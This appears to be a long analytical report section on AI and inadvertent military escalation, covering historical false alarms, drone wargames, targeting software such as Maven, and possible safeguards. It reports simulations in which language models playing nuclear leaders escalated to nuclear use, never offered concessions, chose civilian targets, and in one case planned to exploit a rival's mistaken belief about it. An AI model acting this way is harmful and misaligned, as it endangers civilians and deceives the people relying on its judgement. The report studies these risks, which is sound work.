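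Some invented numbers show how much the setting matters. In a calm year, suppose that commanders misread such an incident 20 per cent of the time, that no convincing explanation arrives in time in 30 per cent of those cases, and that 30 per cent of what remains leads to a forceful reply. In a crisis, suppose that each figure is 80 per cent:

$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \approx 0.02 \qquad\qquad 0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

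The same typing error leads to an exchange of fire about 2% of the time in the calm year and about 50% of the time in the crisis. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials called off the boarding before it began, so China had no action to interpret.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Leaders may also attack because they fear that the other side is about to. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". His example was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar in the dark. Both would prefer that the burglar left. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar will, and the burglar may shoot because he can guess what the householder is thinking.

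A simplified version has two parts. Let S be a country's loss if the enemy strikes first, F its smaller loss if it strikes first itself, and q the probability that the enemy is about to strike. If peace costs nothing, striking first looks better when:

$$qS > F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{F}{S}$$

If S is 100 and F is 80, the country should wait unless it is more than 80 per cent sure that an attack is coming. Suppose new software then finds most of the enemy's mobile launchers, so a first strike would leave the enemy much less to hit back with. F falls to 40, and the required certainty falls to 40 per cent.

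The other part is feedback. Let a be the chance that a country attacks for reasons of its own, including a false alarm, and k the share of its fear that it turns into extra readiness to attack. If both countries are alike, then:

$$q = a + kq, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{a}{1-k}$$

If a is 2 per cent, the chance of attack rises from 4 per cent when k is 0.5 to 20 per cent when k is 0.9. This is because each country reacts more strongly to its fear of the other, not because either has become more hostile.

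Time to verify a warning keeps k low, because a leader who can check it doesn't have to act on fear alone. If one country builds a system that can strike within five minutes of an order, its rival can expect very little notice of an attack and may let its own forces fire on weaker evidence. That gives the first country more to fear. Both countries end up with less time, even though each decision can be sensible on its own.

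Speed doesn't always have this effect. Bombers that can take off quickly are harder to destroy on the ground, so their owner can wait. Schelling favoured forces that could survive a surprise attack for much the same reason.

### From tactical software to nuclear forces

Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that confining AI to tactical uses and keeping it away from decisions on war, as many governments would like to do, won't contain its effects. The OODA loop is American air force officer John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Boyd put most weight on orientation, in which people use their experience and culture to make sense of what they observe.

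Johnson claims that tactical decisions nearly always have strategic effects. Having machines predict and people judge would limit these effects, but he expects that division to blur. Tired officers leave more of their thinking to the software, governments feel pressure to adopt it early as rivals make progress, and whoever chooses what to show a commander shapes his judgement. The software also learns from past data, while the enemy changes his behaviour. Johnson concludes that using AI at the bottom of the chain of command makes human judgement more important at every level.

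Boyd wrote that the lower levels of an organisation work at a faster rhythm than the higher ones, and must stay within that slower rhythm for the organisation to hold together. If a government meets every morning, a battery that can fire every two minutes could fire several hundred times between meetings.

Johnson's argument is theoretical, and part of it would apply to any weapon, since a rifle shot can also start a war. AI mostly adds speed and shared errors, because a fault in one program can appear in every unit that uses it. Johnson wrote in 2022 that AI can't reliably help people understand a strategic situation. That claim now looks too broad, since he made it before staffs had today's language models, but nobody has shown that the newer models do this reliably in a crisis.

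In June 2025, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, made the more specific argument that AI can affect nuclear decisions even when it has no role in launch systems. Governments have concentrated on keeping people in charge of nuclear launches. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control over nuclear weapons. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* cites this agreement as a step against inadvertent war.

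A tactical mistake can become a crisis between states when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. The United States uses the same satellites to warn of nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A cyber-attack on such a satellite, planned with AI for a conventional campaign, could look like an attempt to disable the warning of a nuclear attack. A decision support system can also contribute to a crisis if it shortens deliberation or makes an adversary's intentions look clearer than they are. Software that helps conventional weapons find a state's missiles and submarines may lead that state to fire first for fear of losing them.

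The danger varies by country. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes on warning of an attack. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so these countries have more time to discover that a report is false. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that large and varied arsenals will remain hard to destroy in the near term, and that small ones, such as Pakistan's or North Korea's, are more vulnerable.

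During its war with Russia, Ukraine has used drones, some of them with AI, against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, the kind of targets that worry SIPRI. Russia broadened its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to mention drones, but it has not used nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that the threshold for nuclear use is higher than a list of dangerous targets suggests. But Russia knew who was attacking and roughly why, and had no reason to think Ukraine was preparing a nuclear strike. Russia would have found an American attack on the same radar much harder to interpret.

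CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also presents AI in general as less of a risk. It concludes that the balance of AI capabilities between two states is unlikely to change how much risk of escalation they perceive. Like SIPRI, however, it warns that a state attacking its rival's networks could blind the rival and trigger an automated nuclear response from a system like the Soviet "dead hand".

### A false alarm, an airliner and a stray missile

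Three real errors went very differently, even though all of them involved nuclear-armed states or a state on the edge of war.

| | Soviet warning centre, 1983 | Flight PS752, 2020 | Indian missile, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure between people and machines | Software read sunlight on clouds as missile launches and rated the warning highly reliable | A crew moved its launcher without realigning it, so the screen gave the wrong direction for an airliner | A crew launched a missile during an inspection with its combat connectors still plugged in |
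| Who could reach whom | The duty officer could telephone his superiors and question his staff | The operator's message did not reach his coordination centre | India had a military hotline to Pakistan but apparently did not use it promptly |
| Time to decide | Several minutes | Less than a minute | Under seven minutes of flight |
| What limited the harm | The officer reported a malfunction, and ground radar saw nothing | The governments that lost citizens were not fighting Iran | The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan held back |

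Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Tensions were already high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Petrov reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. By his own account, he reported the alarm as false after about five minutes, although Chernavskikh and Palayer write that he chose not to report it.

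Petrov's reasoning was good, as an example with assumed numbers can illustrate. Suppose that the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and that the system gave a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. The odds that an alarm was real would then be 1 to 10, or about 9 per cent. If one in fifty real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but one in two false alarms would show so few, the odds fall to 1 to 250. Petrov was less confident, and later said he had thought the chances were about even.

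The claim that one man saved the world is exaggerated, because his superiors would probably have wanted confirmation from ground radar before advising a launch, and the radar would have detected no missiles. But they would have had less time to decide, and a trained officer would have told them the attack was real.

On 8 January 2020, a Revolutionary Guard operator in Tehran mistook a passenger aircraft on his screen for a threat and fired two missiles at it. The aircraft was Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off for Kyiv, and all 176 people on board died. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq to avenge the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation.

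Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a 107-degree alignment error, made when the crew moved its launcher. The airliner was south-east of the battery and climbing north-west, but the operator's screen showed it to the west, heading north-east. The operator reported it, received no reply and fired without the permission his orders required. This is Iran's account of its own mistake, and it does not explain why the authorities had left the airspace open to airliners that night.

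Petrov and the operator both had to interpret a wrong display during a tense week. But Petrov had minutes to decide, colleagues to ask and a working telephone. He also knew what a real attack should look like, and five missiles didn't fit. The operator had been told to expect a cruise missile, and a single fast object over Tehran fit that description.

The shootdown resulted from escalation but caused little further escalation. Most of the dead were Iranian citizens or had ties to Canada, and neither Canada nor Ukraine was likely to respond with force. Iran denied responsibility for three days, and the dispute became a legal one. Three days of denial would have been far more dangerous if the operator had hit an American airliner.

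The Indian case came closest to a direct test between nuclear rivals. On 9 March 2022 a BrahMos cruise missile flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan at nearly three times the speed of sound and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers, and the air force told a court that the crew had known the missile's connectors were plugged in and had failed to stop the launch.

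Pakistan's air force tracked the missile while it was still over India, but nobody on the ground could have known what it carried. India took two days to publicly admit the launch. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because an initial assessment suggested that something was amiss. A single missile, with no explosion and no second launch, was an unlikely way to start a war. Petrov relied on the same argument, and it worked in both cases because the error was small.

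The timing also helped, because the two armies had renewed a ceasefire a year earlier. If the same missile had been fired in February 2019, during the week their air forces were fighting over Kashmir, Pakistan might well have interpreted it differently. India's explanation had almost no effect on the outcome, since it came long after Pakistan had decided what to do.

### When the loss is only a machine

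Three cases can't show how often leaders hold back. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has tested whether deaths in an attack affect leaders' restraint. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate.

He ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team of three to five acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams heard that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed aircraft and all four people on board had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

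None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, and all three of the others did. Seven is a tiny number, but the split was complete. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams who wanted strikes would be exactly the three who had lost a crew is:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{7}{3}} = \frac{1}{35} \approx 3\%$$

The teams' discussions help explain this result. Members of the drone teams made jokes, and one proposed sending Katunia a bill. They still worried about looking weak, and suggested protests, fighter escorts and higher alert levels. In the other teams, an army colonel said that the gloves were off. In a separate survey experiment with 158 American officers, officers also wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued.

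On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to the absence of a human on board. President Trump came close to bombing Iran but called off the strike, saying it would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States responded with a cyber-attack.

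Such restraint can come with more frequent incidents. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg said that states are more willing to send drones into disputes, and another of his wargames suggested that rivals are more willing to shoot them down. In a hypothetical case, crewed flights lead to two incidents a year, and 10 per cent of these escalate, compared with 1 per cent of drone incidents. Drones would then lead to fewer escalations as long as they caused fewer than 20 incidents a year.

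The wargames also concerned a deliberate attack on a machine. A mistake by a machine is a different problem because it may kill people on the other side, for example if an autonomous boat rams a patrol vessel. The victims' government would take little comfort from the fact that the boat had no crew.

Survey experiments on accidents with AI weapons mostly do not answer this question. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied how autonomous a system was and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. *Algorithmic Aversion?* tested how far the risk of accidents affects public attitudes to autonomous weapons. Both studies concern what a government's own voters will tolerate. To learn about escalation,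 researchers would have to tell people that a foreign machine had killed their country's soldiers, vary whether its owner blamed a software fault, and ask what their government should do.

### Language models as leaders

Other studies have used no human players. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated crises in which three language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models were given descriptions of them without numbers.

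| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened in about 7 per cent of moves.

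GPT-5.2's behavior differed more than the other models' between open-ended games and games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

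The simulation's treatment of accidents is most relevant to how errors escalate. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. The models sometimes tried to take advantage of them instead of explaining them. In one game, Gemini proposed in its written reasoning to exploit its rival's mistaken belief that Gemini was reckless.

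All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised a less severe choice to all-out war. Three cases are too few to support the ratio in the title of a forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The accidents' effects also depended on GPT-5.2's choices, since it had just chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, both severe enough for an accident to turn them into all-out war. The rule could only make actions more severe, whereas real accidents can also make them less severe, as when a missile fails to launch.

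A bigger problem is that the game rewards escalation. The side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of five points wins. A player who offers a concession therefore loses ground whenever the rival doesn't match it, and a player who starts a nuclear war can win. Under those rules, the models' refusal to concede is much less surprising. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Developers have since replaced all three models.

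In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) examined a lower-level decision, the choice of targets. He ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models sometimes selected civilian targets. LLaMA chose about 3.5 per simulation and Gemini 0.9. The models' tolerance for civilian deaths, measured by the casualties assigned to each chosen action, rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns. Human commanders might also accept more deaths as a war gets worse, and the simulations had no human players, so it's hard to tell whether the models differ from them.

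Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024. They ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts working in teams, and gave the same decisions to language models. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Lamparth and colleagues also found considerable broad agreement between the models and the experts, which later accounts tend to leave out. The models barely changed their answers when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. SIPRI credits the comparison with humans to a different 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, but language models ran all the countries in that study.

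### From a simulated president to a staff with an adviser

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Military staff would ask a model for options, debate them and send some up the chain of command. This would reduce the influence of the model's tendencies on the decision but not eliminate it.

Suppose that a staff on its own would recommend a strike in 20 per cent of crises, and that a model would do so in 60 per cent, independently of the staff. When they disagree, the staff gives way one time in five, which is close to the estimated rate at which the young public in the aircraft experiment followed wrong advice. The staff's rate of recommending strikes then becomes:

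$$0.20 + (0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.2) - (0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.2) = 0.28$$

It rises from 20 to 28 per cent, well below the model's 60 per cent. Whether that matters depends on how good the extra recommendations are, which the simulations can't measure.

The missing concessions may carry over to real crises more readily than the nuclear strikes. An officer who reads "launch a tactical nuclear weapon" will notice it and object, but if a model lists five options and none of them gives the adversary anything, he may not notice the omission. Kennedy's advisers in 1962 spent much of their time on how to let Khrushchev back down. A model would probably supply such options if asked, but someone on the staff would have to think to ask.

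Sensitivity to deadlines could also carry over to staff work. A staff officer who adds "the commander needs this by 0600" to a request may get harsher options than he would have without it, and he would have no reason to suspect that the deadline was the cause. Researchers could test this easily by giving a model the same intelligence file a hundred times, with and without a deadline, and counting how many of the proposed options involve force. A fuller test would give military staffs a crisis with and without AI advice and compare what they recommend. None of the simulations described here made that comparison.

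### Whether better sensing buys time

The argument for using AI in a crisis is that leaders who get more information sooner can take longer to decide. All three of the real errors support this to some extent. A second sensor that recognised sunlight on clouds would have spared Petrov five minutes of doubt about whether the warning was real. Software that compared the Iranian radar track with the airport's departures would have matched it to an airliner. In Pakistan, good tracking seems to have helped the air force see that there was only one missile.

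In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) grants that human leaders have a dismal record of judging whether a war will go well, and that revenge and fear have often driven them. He also accepts that software has no grievances and can sort far more data. But he doubts that it can estimate the chance that a limited strike will grow into a war. Escalation depends on will and luck, and cases differ so much that past ones may be a poor guide. He worries most that a percentage on a screen will stop leaders from asking what they want the strike to achieve.

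His doubts apply much less to sensing, and in each of the three cases the error concerned a physical fact.

Faster analysis is a weaker argument, because a rival can cancel out the time saved. Suppose missiles take 30 minutes to arrive. Detection and analysis take 10 minutes, gathering the leaders takes 8 and carrying out a launch order takes 5, which leaves 7 minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and analysis to 2 minutes, the leaders have 15 minutes. But if the rival is worried by this or by something else and moves its missiles closer, reducing the flight time to 20 minutes, the leaders have only 5 minutes, 2 fewer than they had without AI.

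Leaders may also be tempted to remove people from the process to look more determined. Payne cites experiments in which automated systems could make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. British members of parliament took part in one of them, and the effect appeared only in limited circumstances. A leader who automates for this reason strengthens the threat but loses the chance that someone like Petrov will doubt the alarm.

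The 30-minute calculation applies only to a country that intends to launch before the enemy's missiles land. A government whose submarines would survive the attack can wait until the missiles explode or the warning proves false, and then take days to decide on a reply. An extra eight minutes from better software would help such a government only a little.

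## Safeguards and what each one costs

A false report is easiest to stop before it leaves the analyst's desk, when she can recheck her source in a few minutes and nobody has yet sent a ship or aircraft. Later safeguards involve more people and take longer, and those between states also need a rival's cooperation.

### At the analyst's desk

Operators seem to check a program more carefully once they have seen it fail. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with the help of a fault-diagnosis program. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the program's advice significantly more, though the training did not completely solve the problem. The experiment was small and had no military content. The West Point cadets' greater caution towards untested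 advisers is consistent with this result, but the survey could not show that training had caused it.

Training operators with planted errors mainly takes instructors' and students' time. The basic Maven course in Puerto Rico lasted six hours, so an afternoon of planted errors would lengthen it by more than half. Instructors would have to repeat the lesson whenever a supplier changes the model. Operators may also learn to reject good advice if a program fails in one practice case out of five but only one real case in a hundred.

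According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. A display of the program's confidence in each case might help them more than an average error rate. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) put 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with a program that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the program was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated reading of its confidence. The pilots with the reading had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

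This is better evidence than most military safeguards have. But a pilot finds out quickly whether she has dealt with the ice, while a targeting officer may never learn that she approved the wrong building. The confidence reading also has to be accurate. If labels marked "85 per cent" are right only 60 per cent of the time, the display will mislead people who would otherwise have checked. To test its accuracy, developers need hundreds of images of vehicles whose identity they already know.

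Showing how old the intelligence is takes much less effort. Putting the date of the latest image next to the Minab site would have required no prediction. But officers may stop noticing such warnings if a third of their files carry one.

A cap on caseload is meant to prevent officers from rushing approvals. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. If every target needed a ten-minute review, 1,000 targets would require 14 officers working twelve-hour shifts without breaks, and 5,000 would require about 70. A headquarters that can't find 70 officers has to shorten the reviews or leave some targets alone, and a cap rules out shortening the reviews.

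There seems to be no published trial of a cap in a targeting cell. Operators in the cruise-missile experiment did worse with 16 missiles, which supports having a limit but doesn't show what it should be for targeting. Medicine has a precedent. In 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff had missed cancers, Congress called for limits on how many cervical smears one person could examine. The maximum is now 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or almost five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the slides that staff judged normal, to find errors of omission.

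If 11 targets arrive each hour and a cap lets an officer clear only 8, the other 3 wait or go to someone else. The delay does little harm if they are bunkers, but it could lead to deaths if they are launchers about to fire at a city. A workable cap would therefore need an exemption for urgent defence, and staff who wanted a quick decision would have a reason to call their target urgent.

### Between one level and the next

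The report that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo looked like any other intelligence report. A label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have led a reader to go back to the manifest much earlier. The Pentagon already has a similar rule for software. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers are to treat AI-generated code as unverified and record the models and important datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must also review AI-made changes to any function that affects safety or security. The guidance doesn't cover intelligence reports, but much of its wording could apply to them.

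It is hard to decide which uses of AI to label. Suppose 90 of 100 reports used AI, mostly for translation or spelling, including five that took their central claim from a model. If all 90 carry the same label, readers will soon ignore it. Labeling only the five claims would be far more useful, but the analyst has to identify them, and she may be the person who trusted the model. Labels could also increase algorithm aversion and lead readers to discard a correct warning.

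A provenance record does more than a label because it can cover each claim separately. Since 2007, US intelligence agencies have required finished analysis to identify its sources. If a record accompanied every claim, a reader could see that three reports about a cargo were copies of one. Staff could also find every document that relied on a source later found to be false. That might have caught the fabricated Iraqi report that analysts kept using after 2002. The evidence for provenance records comes mostly from failures like that one, where nobody had them.

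Software can do most of the record-keeping, so secrecy is probably a bigger problem than time. A brigade may not be allowed to know that a claim came from a particular intercepted phone, but it could see a source number instead and recognize that two reports with the same number are not independent. A provenance record can't include information that nobody connected to the claim, however. Even a complete record of the main targeting database's sources would not have mentioned the analyst's 2019 note about Minab, which was in a separate system.

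Someone has to look at the place again to catch an error like that. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, reports that Central Command officers reportedly made targeting coordinates for the Minab strike without checking the Defense Intelligence Agency's data against current imagery. Defense One (2026) attributes the error to speed, arguing that staff selected targets faster than they could compare different agencies' data. It infers this from the outcome, and staff could also have skipped the comparison because they believed Maven had made it.

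According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military reviewers already normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison at Minab. In the earlier calculation on dependent checks, one reviewer who went back to the original evidence caught more errors than three who read the same file, so an extra officer is probably best assigned to this comparison. It requires a recent image of every site, but satellites are also needed for other tasks, and a mobile launcher may leave before the new image arrives.

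The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme gave this job to separate staff. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the programme began in 2022 and called for real-time maps of where civilians were and closer analysis of risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. They may well be right, but they were giving their judgement rather than comparing strikes with and without the programme.

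The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, citing The Intercept, reports that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 people to nine, and that the remaining staff may not investigate incidents such as Minab. A defence official claimed that Maven offered a "better layer of protection". Forty people is a tiny staff for the Pentagon, so the programme's main drawback was probably that it could delay and restrict commanders.

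Rules on who may intervene address the problems of Takur Ghar, where control moved to the staff that had the best video but the worst radios. Two rules would fit the cases. The first would let a superior order a pause at any time, but require him to give a new fact or a reason why the stakes are higher if he wants the staff to act sooner. The second would bar anyone from taking control of an operation unless he can talk to the people in it. Following these rules would take time, and a general may have a secret reason that he can't share with a captain.

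A right to halt a strike becomes costly when many people hold it. If each of five people would stop half of the wrong strikes and 3 per cent of the right ones, independently of the others, the shares that at least one of them would stop are:

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.97^5 \approx 0.14$$

They would prevent nearly all the wrong strikes, but also one in seven of the right ones. They would prevent fewer wrong strikes if they all relied on the same file.

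### How the military changed Maven after Minab

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. According to the summary in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, also relaying Bloomberg, quotes a source who said the new tools look for errors "that human review may have missed".

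These changes address the Minab error directly, but Maven can't correct the official databases it draws on. If Maven flags a school, an analyst still has to get the agency that owns the record to change it. Until then, anyone working outside Maven still sees the old label. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause deadly errors.

The Pentagon has published no test of the changes. As of 23 October, it had not published its inquiry into the strike either, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), so outsiders can't compare the changes with the causes the inquiry found. A test would be fairly simple. Staff could run 1,000 old files through the system, including 34 for sites that have since become civilian, as in the earlier example of an ageing target list. If the software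 found 80 per cent of the 34 and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, it would flag about 75 files, 27 of them correctly. Staff would need about 38 hours to examine them at half an hour each.

That is a small burden for finding 27 civilian sites. But about seven others would remain in the unflagged files, and officers might now check those files less because the software had already screened them. They would then be relying on a check with an unknown error rate.

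The nearest thing to field evidence is from Somalia, and it concerns a much older system. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures behind this, which come from Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties:

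| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for more than half of the rise in deaths, but deaths per strike also grew by about a third. Maven may have had little to do with either. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a standard of near certainty for strikes there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not separate Maven's effect from that of the declaration. The figures count against the claim that the early software made strikes safer, but they don't show whether the 2026 changes work.

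CSIS is more optimistic. It says Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, because users share one live picture and people can check the software's labels. These design features show that staff could work faster and just as carefully, but not that they do so in practice.

### Across the organisation

CSET recommends that commanders of units with decision support systems decide when, where and for what purpose staff may use them. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam, and units would regularly recertify their use of the system. Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer, modelled on existing safety officers, who would record flaws and user mistakes and report them to a higher authority. Such reports would help because each headquarters sees only its own cases and can't easily find out how often a program fails. The proposals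 are sensible, but CSET gives no results from units that have tried them.

Repeated certification conflicts most directly with the Pentagon's current policy of putting new commercial models into service within 30 days of release. If a supplier replaces its model every two months and a unit needs two weeks to certify each version, the unit goes without the latest model nearly a quarter of the time, though it could keep using the old version during certification.

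Responsible AI officers require dedicated posts, and the Pentagon has not filled all the ones it has. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office report published on 14 October. In 2023, the division that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines received authority to hire ten people. By February 2026, it had filled three of those posts and was unlikely to fill the rest.

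The agency also surveyed ten officials building AI weapons and tools, drawn from more than 300 such projects. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo, which doesn't bind staff the way a department instruction would.

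Incident reports need few extra staff, but people have to be willing to file them. An analyst who expects a reprimand for using a chatbot carelessly will probably correct the error and say nothing, so the unit has to protect her, as the crew of the Carl Vinson did with the sailor who lost a tool. Reports also cover only known mistakes, so they don't give an error rate. To estimate one, a unit has to re-check a large random sample of approved files. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 300 files would contain no errors about one time in twenty, so finding none would not prove much. At ten minutes each, those 300 checks would take 50 hours.

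### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the best-known American rule on autonomy in weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains its categories. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It counts as operator-supervised if an operator monitors it and can stop it, as with Patriot's automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

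The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2016, American diplomats called that phrase deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the setting. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The directive also doesn't require a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected an Army colonel who had said that it did. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

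Most of the errors described in earlier sections happened before a weapon selected anything. At Minab, people approved a target and sent Tomahawks to it. Even if Maven had put the school at the top of the list, the strike would not have involved an autonomous weapon as the directive defines it. Just Security says it is unclear how the directive's categories apply to software that proposes courses of action, and suggests that autonomy may come to lie in a network of systems rather than in any one weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

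The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons does mention functions that Maven also performs, such as pointing out potential targets and prioritising them. But the directive treats these as functions of a weapon system, and it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the special senior review that many autonomous ones need. Decision support systems also remain subject to other rules. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, lists the law of war, treaties and rules of engagement among the limits on anyone who authorises a weapon's use, and these apply whatever software produced the target file.

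Extending the senior review to all decision support would be slow. Transportation Command reportedly built about 33 applications in two weeks, and a team that took a week to review each one would have needed about eight months. A narrower rule could cover only software that identifies or ranks targets, or estimates civilian harm. Oliverio reported doubts about human approval from the congressional hearing of 16 September. Those doubts support a rule that covers the software's earlier work as well as the final approval.

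In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed by late October, and by the end of November the Pentagon did not seem to have published a new version. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that committees in both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI, and that the Senate's draft would also have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills. It was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass these provisions. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the department would change its policy too fast, without thinking about the consequences.

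### Between states

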